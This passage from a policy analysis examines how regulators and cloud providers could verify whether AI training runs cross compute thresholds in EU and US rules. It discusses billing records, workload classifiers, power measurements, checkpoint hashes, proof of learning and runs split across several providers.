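If the customer with 200 million hours used them all for research and divided them in the same way, its final runs would have taken 20 million hours in total. Even at the H100's 16-bit peak, that is only 7 × 10^25 operations. None of the customer's models would exceed the 10^26 threshold, although the ceiling calculated from all its billed hours would be seven times that threshold.

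Total spending is also a poor guide to whether final runs are growing. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's research computing was projected to rise to about $9 billion in 2025, yet the final training run for GPT-5, released that year, used less compute than the one for GPT-4.5. A regulator who had seen only the bills would probably have guessed that GPT-5's run used more. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's commitments for 2026 come to about $50 billion for computing of all kinds, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

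Epoch AI says other developers also spend more on experiments than on final runs, but its 10% figure is for one company in one year, so a regulator shouldn't apply it to every developer. A newcomer that copies methods others have tested needs fewer experiments, so its final run could take up a much larger share of its smaller total spending.

### What a cloud provider can observe

Workload classification means inferring from outside signals what kind of job the chips are doing. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a very large training run to be recognisable because it would occupy tens of thousands of accelerators and keep them busy at a fairly constant rate. The machines would exchange data with each other in regular patterns, because each handles part of the same calculation, and would exchange little with the internet. A service with millions of users looks different, since requests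 keep arriving from outside and demand rises and falls.

The table shows which kinds of records cloud providers already keep. It is based partly on six interviews that Heim and colleagues held with commercial cloud providers in late 2023 and early 2024.

| Type of record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Can the customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Hardly at all |
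| Cluster | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes, to monitor and maintain the service | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| Individual machine | How busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers do | To some extent, probably at a cost in speed |
| The job itself | Code, training data, settings | No, and they normally can't inspect it | Not applicable without access |

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) lists similar signals and notes that network switches could supply some of the measurements. If secure hardware in the chips produced the readings, a regulator could be more confident that they came from the machines in question.

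Traffic between machines can be useful even if nobody can classify the jobs. Machines that constantly exchange data are probably working on the same job, so the provider could use the traffic to divide the 200 million hours into separate jobs. If the largest job took 20 million hours, it couldn't have reached 10^26 operations at 16-bit precision, whether or not it was training. This is less ambitious than classification and probably more reliable, but it works only if the customer didn't split the training of one model across several jobs.

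### How accurate the classifiers are

Heim and colleagues describe an early source of evidence, the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which contains measurements from more than 3,000 jobs on accelerators. Classifiers trained on this data distinguished AI jobs across ten model architectures (basic neural network designs) with 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but recognising a model's design is a different task from recognising whether someone is training the model or using it.

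Heim and colleagues also doubt that such results would carry over to a commercial cloud. The researchers mostly ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than real customers' would be. They also used only a few hardware configurations and sizes. An error rate of 5% may be too high when a mistake means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, tested whether training can be told apart from other work on newer chips. They used nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature and memory use, and sampled them once a second. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine types of GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200. Their classifier told training from everything else with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly labelled 3.06% of the other work as training. When they tested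 it on a type of chip that they had left out of its training data, it did almost as well or better.

The readings come from the chip's own software interface. This is less of a problem for a cloud provider than for a regulator inspecting a developer's own data centre, because a customer that rents chips normally doesn't control the underlying system that reports the readings.

An outsider can also measure power without using the chip's software. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of a single Nvidia H200, a successor to the H100. They made 930 five-second recordings, covering 17 language models and 25 kinds of non-AI work. Their classifier distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that weren't in its training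 data. The clearest sign of training was a drop in power when the chip updated the model's weights, because the chip draws less power while it moves data in and out of memory.

A probe on every chip would be impractical in a large data centre, so *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) examines what a single meter on the whole building could detect. In a large training run, thousands of chips calculate together and then pause together to exchange results, about once a second, so the building's power draw rises and falls with them. The paper's method tracks this rhythm even as it drifts, and needs only two meter readings a second. It detected at least 96% of undisguised training in five-minute samples, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

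However, all the power data in that last study came from a simulation. Its model of training is based on published measurements, but the researchers had to build the model of inference themselves and haven't checked it against a real facility. Rahman and Tajdari used real machines, the largest of which had eight accelerators. The customer in the example has 23,000, and none of these studies measured a cluster close to that size.

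Customers may also try to disguise training as other work. In all three studies, some disguises reduced detection, but disguise makes training more expensive. In Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, it cut training speed by 28% to 69%, so the same training would take between 1.4 and about 3 times as many accelerator-hours. The provider would bill for the extra hours, and the larger total would make the run easier to notice.

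Many of a developer's experiments are themselves training runs, so even a classifier that identified training perfectly wouldn't show which runs, if any, used more than 10^26 operations. The regulator would also need to know how much compute each run used.

### Why most flags could be wrong

Reportable runs are rare, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than real detections. Suppose cloud providers examine 1,000 jobs, 10 of which are training runs that the law requires someone to report. The classifier is right 95% of the time for both kinds of job. On average:

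- it flags 9.5 of the 10 reportable runs
- it also flags 49.5 of the 990 other jobs.

That makes 59 flags, and about five out of six of them are false. If the classifier instead had the error rates that Rahman and Tajdari measured, it would flag 9.9 reportable runs and about 30 other jobs, so three out of four flags would still be false. For half of the flags to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to drop to about 1%.

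The simplest remedy is to run the classifier on fewer jobs. Heim and colleagues suggest starting with the hardware a customer has booked and ignoring the vast majority of jobs, which are far too small to matter. Suppose only 40 of the 1,000 jobs used enough accelerator-hours to reach 10^26 operations at peak speed, including all 10 reportable ones. At the same 5% error rate, the classifier would flag 9.5 reportable runs and only 1.5 others. Almost all the improvement comes from the billing records, which are also the hardest for customers to distort.

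Watching for longer also helps. A training run of this size lasts weeks or months, so a provider doesn't have to judge from five minutes of readings. When Kimpson and colleagues combined a whole day of simulated readings, they got three false alarms in 2,000 cases without a large training run. But combining readings mainly removes random errors. Kimpson and colleagues warn that some legitimate work, such as running a model over a huge batch of documents, can have the same rhythm as training. A job like that could look like training for as long as it runs.

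The effect of a false flag also depends on how the provider responds. Heim and colleagues propose that providers ask large customers to declare what they intend to run, compare the declaration with the classifier's result, and follow up if the two disagree or the result is uncertain. A customer flagged by mistake would then have to explain its workload to the provider. If providers had to send every flag straight to the regulator, most of the customers they reported would have done nothing wrong.

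### Reinforcement learning mixes training with generation

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. Writing those answers involves the same calculations as answering a user. In the earlier example, where a model writes 100 answers and trains on the best 10, the writing took about 77% of the compute. The European Commission's guidelines count all of the compute towards the model's total, but most of it would look like inference to an outside observer.

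This could change the result of a check. If a developer uses 1.2 × 10^26 operations for reinforcement learning in those proportions, only about 2.8 × 10^25 of them go into adjusting the weights. A regulator who counted only the hours that a classifier labelled as training might conclude that the developer was far below the 10^26 threshold.

There is little evidence on how well classifiers handle reinforcement learning. Heim and colleagues' judgment that classification is "likely feasible" covers large-scale inference and large-scale pre-training, which is the first and usually longest stage of training and uses a broad body of text. Rahman and Tajdari don't include reinforcement learning in their list of ordinary training jobs, and it isn't one of the three training methods that Gargiulo and Kulp recorded. In both studies, the hardest jobs to classify were those that mixed a little training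 into a lot of inference. The researchers created those mixtures to imitate a customer with something to hide, but a developer doing reinforcement learning may produce a similar mixture without trying to hide anything.

External network traffic may help to identify answers generated for training, since they don't have to leave the data centre. But neither do answers that a developer generates to test a model or to build a dataset it may never use. Whether such text counts towards a model's training compute can depend on what the developer does with it weeks later, which a provider couldn't know even from observing the chips perfectly at the time.

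Ansari expects the problem to grow. The distinction between training and inference may stop being a reliable basis for regulation as the two become technically more alike and as developers put more computation into models after the main training run. Ansari also finds that nobody has yet produced a comprehensive framework for governing inference compute.

### Accounting for every hour

A regulator could avoid much of this guesswork by requiring the customer to declare all its jobs and then checking that those jobs account for the hours billed. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a version of this for treaties between states. Inspectors would first verify that the declared work took place as described. They would then show that no large amount of computing was left over in the known data centres, and look for undeclared ones.

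The register described by Scher and Thiergart works on the same principle. Fewer than 28 million hours may remain unexplained at 16-bit precision, so the customer with 200 million hours has to account for more than 172 million of them, or 86%. If the customer could have trained with 8-bit numbers, the limit falls to 14 million hours and it has to account for 93%.

Inspectors could check a small random sample of the register, because a hidden run large enough to matter would take up much of the customer's capacity. If a run needed 70 million hours and the customer declared them all as other work, 35% of the register would be false. Inspectors who checked 10 billed hours at random, and could always recognise a false entry, would miss the deception only about 1% of the time. A hidden run at peak speed would take just 28 million hours, or 14% of the register, and inspectors would need to check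 about 30 hours for the same confidence.

Recognising a false entry is harder. An inspector would have to repeat part of the declared job and compare the results, which requires the customer's code and data, the right version of the model, and a computer that both sides trust. The inspector would also have to work out how long the job should have taken, because a customer might declare a real job but claim that it took 100 hours when it needed only 60, leaving 40 hours for something else. Baker and colleagues say that estimating a job's best achievable efficiency is an unsolved research problem, and that many of the technologies they describe haven't yet been built or tested under pressure.

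Inspectors could try to detect undeclared work by measuring power, since every calculation uses energy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how far this would limit such work. A chip's energy use per operation depends on the precision of the numbers, the data and the chip's voltage. If inspectors can't observe these, they have to accept any reading that an honest customer could have produced. A customer whose declared work used less energy than the highest acceptable reading could then use the difference for undeclared work.

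The researchers used measurements on Nvidia A100s to calculate the most hidden work that a power reading alone couldn't rule out. In the worst case, it was 1.16 times the most work the machine could have done in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because hidden work could use a shorter, faster format. This upper bound is cautious, and a real machine may not be able to reach it. When they let inspectors repeat the declared work under the same operating conditions and added further restrictions, the bound fell to 0.059.

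If the best figure, 5.9%, also held for H100s, it would be good enough for the customer in the example. That customer's chips could have performed 7.1 × 10^26 operations at their 16-bit peak, and 5.9% of that is about 4.2 × 10^25, less than half the 10^26 threshold. But a customer with more than about 480 million H100-hours could hide a run above the threshold within the same 5.9%. The method therefore becomes less useful as developers get bigger, unless inspectors can check parts of a customer's capacity separately.

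A cloud provider would have more evidence than the inspectors in this study, who have only power meter readings and face an operator who fully controls the machines. The provider could compare the power readings with the chips' performance counters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* suggests building meters into the chips to record clock cycles or other signs of activity.

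Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a way to check declarations without repeating the jobs. He recorded the current that one H200 drew while idle and while running a small language model, then fitted a detector to those recordings alone, with no examples of training. The detector flagged at least 99.9% of the samples that contained training and raised only one alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. An alarm indicated undeclared work, which could have been training or an unrelated scientific calculation.

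The detector worked only if Kimpson had recorded every kind of declared work beforehand. When he left out the idle recordings, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time that the chip was idle. Recordings from a single day also didn't carry over well to other days. More seriously, if someone trains a model during the recording session, the detector can learn to treat training as normal and then miss it. Inspectors would have to supervise the recordings and regularly test the detector with training they had arranged themselves.

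This approach works better in a data centre that serves the same few models every day than in one used for research. Researchers change their experiments constantly, and much of their declared work would be training. Kimpson tested whether the detector could tell training from declared inference, but not whether it could tell an undeclared training run from a declared one.

Even a complete and accurate register would list only jobs, so it would not show when several of them trained the same model. The customer with 200 million hours might accurately declare four training runs of 20 million hours each, every one too small to reach 10^26 operations even at the chips' peak 16-bit rate. If all four trained the same model, it would have taken about 1.1 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation.

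## Can rented compute be tied to one model?

A developer can build one model over many months on chips from several suppliers, then reuse the early stages for its next product. The legal thresholds apply to each model, so a regulator has to find out which of the developer's computing jobs contributed to which model before comparing cloud bills with a threshold.

### How a model is built

Pre-training gives a model its general abilities. During and after it, the developer saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's current weights. The developer can load a checkpoint onto different machines months later and continue training. A finished model therefore has a lineage, which consists of the chain of checkpoints that led to it and any data or other models the developer used along the way.

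Pre-training produces a base model. The developer might next train it on newer text to update its knowledge. Fine-tuning then uses a much smaller set of examples to teach the model a particular behaviour, such as following instructions. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* describes reasoning training, which helps models work through harder problems, as a series of stages combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning.

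Other models can contribute too:

- Another model can write synthetic data, such as practice problems with worked solutions, for the new model to learn from.
- In distillation, the developer trains a model, usually a smaller one, to imitate the answers of a stronger one.
- In merging, the developer combines the weights of two or more trained models, for example by averaging them.

Merging two models takes almost no computation. If each has a trillion weights, averaging them takes about 2 × 10^12 operations, which an H100 at its 16-bit peak could perform in two thousandths of a second, though loading the weights would take much longer. The merger wouldn't be visible in a cloud bill, even though the new model benefits from both earlier training runs.

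### What the European guidelines count

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set a general rule that developers should "account for all compute that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities". The table shows how the guidelines apply this rule to the 10^25 threshold.

| Computation used for | Does it count? |
|---|---|
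| Pre-training, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Yes |
| Generating private synthetic data, including discarded samples | Yes |
| Training the models that went into a merger | Yes |
| Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible | No |
| Training the stronger model used in distillation | No |
| Training a separate model to score answers in reinforcement learning | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | No |
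| Experiments that helped only through "lessons learnt by humans" | No |

An experiment's category can change. Its compute doesn't count toward the final model if the developer discards the weights and keeps only what it learned, but it does count if the developer later starts training that model from those weights.

The exemption for public data could also change whether a model exceeds the EU threshold. Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations to train a model and 1.5 × 10^24 to generate synthetic data for it. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, just above the threshold. If the developer published the data, the total would apparently fall to 9 × 10^24, although the model and the cloud bills would be the same. Developers may be reluctant to publish the data because rivals could use it.

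Under the guidelines, a model's life begins with its large pre-training run and includes any further development by the same developer, before or after release, so the compute count continues even if the developer calls the result version 2. A developer that first estimates a total below 10^25 operations has to keep monitoring it, and notify the Commission if later training will take the model over the threshold. The cloud provider may have billed most of those operations a year before the notification.

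A developer might argue that training after release doesn't count toward a model's total compute. Recital 111, in the AI Act's introduction, says the total covers activities meant to improve the model "prior to deployment". The Commission could reply that the developer did the extra training before it deployed the new version. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. The Commission's guidelines don't bind developers, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

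### What the American rules count

California's SB 53 also adds together the compute from the training stages, including reinforcement learning. *California’s SB 53*, a guide to the law from the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank, describes the total as "cumulative compute from both initial training and subsequent fine-tuning or modifications".

It is less clear whether generating synthetic data counts. It doesn't change any weights, so it isn't obviously training, fine-tuning or a modification. Answers that a model generates during reinforcement learning presumably count as part of that stage, but a developer that generated the same answers a month earlier in a separate job could argue that they don't.

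Executive Order 14110 covered "any model that was trained using a quantity of computing power greater than" 10^26 operations. Because this wording refers to the whole model, it suggests adding up the compute from all stages. But the order didn't specify whether fine-tuning or synthetic data counted. The Commerce Department's draft rules of September 2024 applied the threshold to each training run instead.

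New York's original RAISE Act had a broader rule on distillation. According to Cooley, it covered any model that a developer distilled from a frontier model, but the amended act dropped it. A developer can therefore distil a model from one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and the compute legally counted toward the new model can still be small. The cloud bill for training the new model would also be small, and it would be accurate.

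### One model, three sets of chips

Suppose a developer pre-trains a base model at provider A in spring, using 7 × 10^25 operations. In autumn it moves to provider B and uses 2 × 10^25 operations for reinforcement learning. It also uses 1.5 × 10^25 operations on its own chips to generate private synthetic data for the autumn training. The total is 1.05 × 10^26 operations.

| Rule | What the total includes | Total | Above 10^26? |
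|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission's guidelines | All three amounts | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, if synthetic data counts | All three amounts | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| SB 53, if synthetic data doesn't count | Pre-training and reinforcement learning | 9 × 10^25 | No |
| Order 14110, if everything counted | All three amounts | 1.05 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Order 14110, if only pre-training counted | Pre-training | 7 × 10^25 | No |
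| Draft rules of September 2024, run by run | The largest run | 7 × 10^25 | No |

The base model's training compute alone is far above the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In California, the model counts as frontier only if the synthetic data is included in its training compute.

Even combined, the two cloud providers' records could not show that the model exceeded 10^26 operations. If both providers had measured every operation, A would have recorded 7 × 10^25 and B 2 × 10^25, for a total of 9 × 10^25. The developer performed the other 1.5 × 10^25 on its own chips, so no cloud provider billed for them.

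Ordinary bills would be harder to interpret than exact measurements. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak during pre-training, but only 5% to 20% during reinforcement learning, because so much of that work is generating answers. Suppose the developer's H100s ran at 35% at provider A and 10% at provider B. Each provider would bill about 56 million accelerator-hours, although A's chips did three and a half times as much work. A regulator that assumed 35% for both would estimate 1.4 × 10^26 operations and wrongly conclude that the rented chips alone had put the model over the threshold.

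The bills also don't show that the autumn training continued the spring training. The developer could have used provider B to train an unrelated model with 2 × 10^25 operations. It would then have two models, both below 10^26, and the bills would be the same.

### Two models from one base

Suppose the developer also fine-tunes the base into a separate coding model, using 1 × 10^25 operations. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* points out that two distinct models may differ only by a small amount of fine-tuning. The coding model's total is 8 × 10^25, and the first model's is still 1.05 × 10^26. These totals add up to 1.85 × 10^26, but the chips performed only 1.15 × 10^26 operations, because both totals include the base's training.

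A regulator can't add up the reported totals for all of a developer's models and compare the sum with its cloud bills. If an honest developer released ten models built from one base, the sum would count the base's training compute ten times, and the developer would appear to have used far more compute than it paid for.

Dividing the base between the models would also be a mistake. If each model received half, the first model's total would fall to 7 × 10^25, and the developer could reduce it further by releasing more models. The regulator has to count the base in full for each model, but only once when it checks the bills.

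The European guidelines may treat both releases as a single model, since the same developer made them from one pre-training run. It isn't clear whether the regulator should then add the two branches together. Fine-tuning the coding model did not contribute to the other model's capabilities, so the general rule suggests leaving that compute out of the other model's total. The choice could matter to a developer near the EU threshold. If a base of 7 × 10^24 operations has two branches of 2 × 10^24 each, the developer has either two models at 9 × 10^24 or one at 1.1 × 10^25.

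### When another company continues the training

Under the European guidelines, a company that modifies another company's model normally takes on a developer's legal duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute. These duties cover only the modification, such as its training data. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that compute is not the only criterion, so a smaller modification could also trigger these duties if it changed the model enough.

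Suppose another company had done the autumn reinforcement learning, using 2 × 10^25 FLOP. It would have stayed below the limit, which is a third of the base model's 7 × 10^25, or about 2.3 × 10^25. If it had also generated the synthetic data, its total would have been 3.5 × 10^25, which is above the limit.

A company that neither knows nor can estimate the original model's compute has to use a fixed limit. For a model with systemic risk, this is a third of the EU threshold, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Reinforcement learning alone would use six times that amount. Whether the company takes on the duties for systemic-risk models could therefore depend on whether the original developer has disclosed its compute.

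A model might also cross the EU threshold without anyone having to notify the Commission. Suppose the original developer used 8 × 10^24 operations and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24, slightly less than a third of the original amount. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, which is over the threshold. Under the one-third rule, the second company normally doesn't become responsible for the modified model, and the first company doesn't seem to be responsible for someone else's changes.

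Orrick also points out that the guidelines don't specify whether successive modifications are counted together. A company could make four modifications, each using 10% of the original compute, and argue that it never reached a third. In 2025, the European Commission expected that few modifications would be large enough yet for the rule to apply, but that the number might grow.

A cloud bill may not show which company modified a model. Some developers let customers fine-tune a model online, using chips the developer rents. The cloud provider bills the developer, although the customer chose the training data. The guidelines suggest that control over the weights may help determine who made the modification.

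### What could connect the records

Heim and colleagues think cloud providers can't verify some details of a job without the customer's code and data, and the source of its starting weights is probably one of them. Provider B could see files arriving before the autumn training. A checkpoint with a trillion weights at two bytes each is about 2 terabytes, but large customers also move datasets and backups of that size, so the transfer wouldn't show that the developer had brought its base model from provider A.

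The simplest way to tie rented compute to a model would be to label it. Cloud billing systems let customers tag the machines they rent so that accountants can assign costs to projects, and training software can give each run an identifier. A regulator could require developers to use one identifier for a model's whole lineage and require providers to include it in their records. This needs no new technology, but developers choose the labels, so a developer that wanted to hide the connection could label jobs for the same model as different projects.

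A checkpoint hash is harder to fake. A hash is a short string of characters that software calculates from a file. If anyone changes a single weight, the hash changes. Nobody can reconstruct the weights from the hash, so the developer could give it to a regulator without revealing the model. Provider A could record the hash of the last checkpoint from the spring training, and provider B the hash of the checkpoint from which the autumn training began. If the two matched, the regulator would have good evidence that the autumn training continued the spring training, provided someone had verified that the jobs used those files.

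A mismatch would prove little, because the developer could have altered one weight before moving the file. An inspector with both sets of weights could compare them directly, since light fine-tuning usually leaves most weights close to their earlier values. The European Commission can request a model's weights during an evaluation, but for this comparison it would also need the base model, which the developer may never have released.

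Labels and hashes don't show how many operations a training run used. Training logs record how many tokens the model processed, on which chips and when, so the regulator could convert the tokens into operations and check the dates against the bills. However, the developer keeps the logs and could edit them. The Commission would have to request the logs separately from the technical documentation. No EU or US rule in force requires cloud providers to record run identifiers or checkpoint hashes.

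### Proving how a model was trained

Researchers have proposed a stronger check, known as proof of learning or, when the aim is to verify the data, proof of training data. The developer keeps a training transcript of regular checkpoints and the code, settings and data used between them. An inspector picks some intervals at random, reruns each from its starting checkpoint, and compares the result with the next checkpoint. Chips don't always add numbers in the same order, which can change the result slightly, so the inspector has to allow some tolerance. A dishonest developer could try to exploit it.

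Repeating even a small part of a large run takes a lot of compute. If the developer saved 1,000 checkpoints at equal intervals during the spring training, repeating 10 of those intervals would take 7 × 10^23 operations. At 35% utilisation, that is about 560,000 H100-hours, or more than three weeks on 1,000 chips. The checkpoint weights would fill about 2 petabytes.

A complete transcript would have to include every stage that changed the weights, from random weights to those of the released model. If the developer omitted the training it did in the spring, the transcript would start with a working model instead of random weights, and if it omitted the reinforcement learning, the final weights wouldn't match the released model's.

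The developer could still leave out the 1.5 × 10^25 operations used to generate its synthetic data, since the transcript would include only the data itself. In this example, those operations bring the model's total above 10^26.

Regulators can't yet rely on partial repetition. In July 2025, Baker and colleagues listed detecting code and data designed to defeat it as an open problem. Another possibility is to install devices that intercept the data passing between chips and check it against the declared job. Baker and colleagues think these could be added to existing clusters, but developers and inspectors would first need suitable devices and a way to analyse the data.

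Secure hardware could reduce the need to repeat the training. Confidential computing protects a job's code and data from the machine's owner, and can let the chip certify what software it is running. In 2024, Heim and colleagues thought that cloud providers might, with more research, use it to let customers prove facts about their training without revealing other details.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose a more ambitious version. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors the data and instructions going in and out. These processors could combine their records across many chips, so a developer could prove that a model's total compute was below a limit without disclosing the exact figure. If provider A, provider B and the developer all used this hardware, it could in principle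 cover all three parts of the example, including the synthetic data. But in April 2025 this was still a proposal, and several technical problems remained. Petrie and colleagues expected that early versions might have to compromise on security and support only simpler rules.

In the meantime, a regulator may learn more from the developer's employees. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use. But the programmes' effectiveness depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal those people are. An engineer who worked on the autumn training would probably know which base model it started from and where the synthetic data came from.

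## What happens when a run is split across providers or sites?

A developer can divide a single training run among several cloud providers, so that no provider bills for all of it. Suppose a run takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations and three providers each supply the chips for a third of it, or 4 × 10^25 operations. If a law made cloud providers report every customer that used more than 10^26 operations for training, none of the three would have to report the developer.

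No law requiring cloud providers to report training runs is in force. Splitting a run wouldn't change the developer's own duties under the state laws, because their threshold applies to the whole model. But a law that brought back provider reports would have a gap for split runs unless legislators planned for it.

### Three customers with the same bill

Most developers that use several providers do so for ordinary commercial reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic each rent from more than one. Such a developer might train three separate models, one with each provider, using 4 × 10^25 operations per model, so no model would exceed 10^26.

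Other developers spread one run over several data centres because no single site has enough electricity. Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025), in *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, put the demand of the largest runs at well above 100 megawatts, about what 80,000 households use, and cite projections of 5 gigawatts or more by 2030. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* explains that this much power is hard to make available in one place and easier to find across several counties or states. A developer might therefore rent from three providers simply because each had some power to spare.

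A third developer might divide the same run to keep each part below the reporting threshold. This is called structuring, a term from banking, where some customers break up a large cash deposit so the bank won't report it. Kryś and colleagues are unsure how likely developers are to try it.

Each provider would have the same billing record in all three situations. At 40% utilisation, 4 × 10^25 operations take about 28 million H100-hours, and the bill would show that number whether the chips trained a whole model or a third of one. Traffic leaving the data centre might show that the machines were exchanging data with machines at other sites, which would help to distinguish a shared run from three separate models. It wouldn't show whether the developer split the run because it was short of power or because it wanted to avoid a report, since the machines would do the same thing in both cases.

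Splitting a run across sites is mainly a problem when the sites belong to different companies. Heim and colleagues expect a provider to detect a run spread over its own data centres fairly easily, because it has the records for all of them.

### How low the reporting line has to be

Legislators could make providers report customers at a fraction of the legal threshold. If the line were a third of 10^26, or about 3.3 × 10^25, all three providers in the example would have to report. More generally, if k is the number of providers that the rule is designed to cover:

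reporting line = threshold ÷ k

If providers report any share of a run larger than the threshold divided by k, every run above the threshold that uses k or fewer providers will produce at least one report. The average share of such a run is larger than the threshold divided by k, and at least one provider's share must be as large as the average.

One report may not establish the total. If the shares were 9 × 10^25, 2 × 10^25 and 1 × 10^25, only the first provider would report, and its figure would still be below 10^26. The regulator would have to ask the other providers about the same customer. The guarantee of at least one report also holds only for up to k providers. With four equal shares, each provider would handle 3 × 10^25, slightly below the reporting threshold. Chips the developer owns count as another provider, but no outside company would report them.

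A lower reporting threshold would lead to more reports on harmless customers. A provider that can't reliably separate training from other work would have to count all of a customer's computing. The table shows how many H100s, running all year at 40% utilisation, would reach the threshold.

| Providers covered (k) | H100s needed under a 10^26 threshold | H100s needed under a 10^25 threshold |
|---|---|---|
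| 1 | 8,000 | 800 |
| 3 | 2,700 | 270 |
| 10 | 800 | 80 |

A company with 270 H100s might use them to run a customer-service chatbot and never train a large model. Under the EU threshold with k set at 3, its provider would still have to report it.

There may be fewer such customers than this suggests. Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, expected few customers to be near the threshold, because most would use either far less compute or far more. If that is right, lowering the threshold from 10^26 to a third of that would add few customers. But they had model developers in mind, and companies that run finished models for millions of users may well fall in between.

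Egan and Heim also suggest that providers set internal warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold, so that they check a customer's identity in time. In the three-provider example, each provider's share is 40% of the threshold, so neither warning would go off.

A law could also effectively lower the threshold by specifying how providers measure compute. If they had to report the compute ceiling, which assumes the hardware runs at top speed throughout, a customer running at 40% utilisation would reach a reported 10^26 operations after 4 × 10^25 real ones. This is equivalent to dividing the threshold by 2.5, and it would put all three providers right at the threshold.

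Heim and colleagues argue that a well-chosen threshold would by itself discourage developers from splitting runs to stay below it. A new generation of models usually takes about ten times as much compute as the one before. If the threshold is slightly above the current generation, a developer would have to split a next-generation run among more than ten providers to keep every share below it, and there may not be that many providers with enough chips.

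The argument works for a run of 10^27 operations but not for the run of 1.2 × 10^26, which two providers could share without either reaching 10^26. The protection is therefore weakest for models just above the threshold. The EU's lower threshold of 10^25 is hard for the largest developers to avoid by splitting a run, since a run of 5 × 10^26 would need more than 50 providers to keep each share below it.

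### Reporting speed as well as totals

Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate how fast a customer uses compute, in operations per second, as well as the total used. The recommendation is meant to address cases where a developer trains a model partly with one provider and then continues with another.

Suppose the developer in the example used its three providers one after another, for 30 days each. Each provider would still record 4 × 10^25 operations, but its chips would have to average 1.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s to finish in 30 days. A run of 10^26 operations over 90 days needs only 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s. If providers had to report any customer that reached 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s, all three would report this developer, although none had recorded a total near 10^26 operations.

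A speed limit set for the whole run wouldn't catch providers that work at the same time. If all three worked in parallel for 90 days, each would average only 5.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. The limit would have to be divided by k, like the total. With three providers, it would fall from 1.3 × 10^19 to about 4.3 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which all three would exceed.

Computing speed is more practical to use than total operations because a provider can calculate a customer's top speed from the number of chips the customer has booked. The provider wouldn't need the forecast of total operations that the January 2024 proposal required.

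A speed limit would also catch short jobs. A customer that rented 38,000 H100s for a weekend would reach 1.3 × 10^19 FLOP/s at 34% utilisation but perform only about 2.2 × 10^24 operations. The rule could exclude most such jobs by applying only to customers that sustain the speed for, say, two weeks.

A developer that is willing to train slowly is harder to deal with. Over 18 months, a run of 10^26 operations needs an average of only 2.1 × 10^18 FLOP/s. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) assumes that no developer would want to spend more than 18 months training a leading model, and that about 100 days is typical. It would count a detection method as effective if evaders had to take three years or more, because better models would have overtaken theirs by then. That standard is reasonable for monitoring the most advanced models but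 less useful for enforcing a fixed threshold, since a model trained with more than 10^26 operations has the same legal status however outdated it is.

### Pooling the records

Someone who added up the three providers' records would find the total. Banks have faced a similar problem for decades. American banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and Egan and Heim describe how customers responded by spreading deposits over several accounts or days.

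In 1986, Congress made it a crime to split a deposit to avoid the bank's report, even if the customer earned the money honestly. (Egan and Heim mistakenly date this offence, called structuring, to the PATRIOT Act of 2001.) An equivalent offence for compute would let a government punish a developer for avoiding provider reports without proving that the model exceeded the threshold. The government would still have to prove that the developer split its run to avoid the reports, and the developer could say, often truthfully, that no single provider had enough power.

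The PATRIOT Act added a different remedy in Section 314(b), which lets banks that have notified the Treasury share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism. Participation is voluntary, and banks that take part are protected from being sued for sharing. A similar rule for cloud providers might achieve little, because it depends on suspicion, and a provider would have no reason to suspect a customer that used 4 × 10^25 operations and paid its bills. Providers would have to share records routinely for every customer above a certain size, so legislators would again have to decide how low to set that threshold.

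Antitrust law may also restrict what competing providers can tell each other about their customers. Egan and Heim think careful design could solve this. They point out that the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission had said that properly designed sharing of cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. Egan and Heim want the agencies to publish similar guidance on sharing information about compute.

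Providers could limit what they reveal with private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find the entries their lists have in common without seeing the rest. If two providers each had 50 large customers, with three in common, they would learn only those three names. Each would still gain commercially useful information, because it would know which of its customers also buy from a rival.

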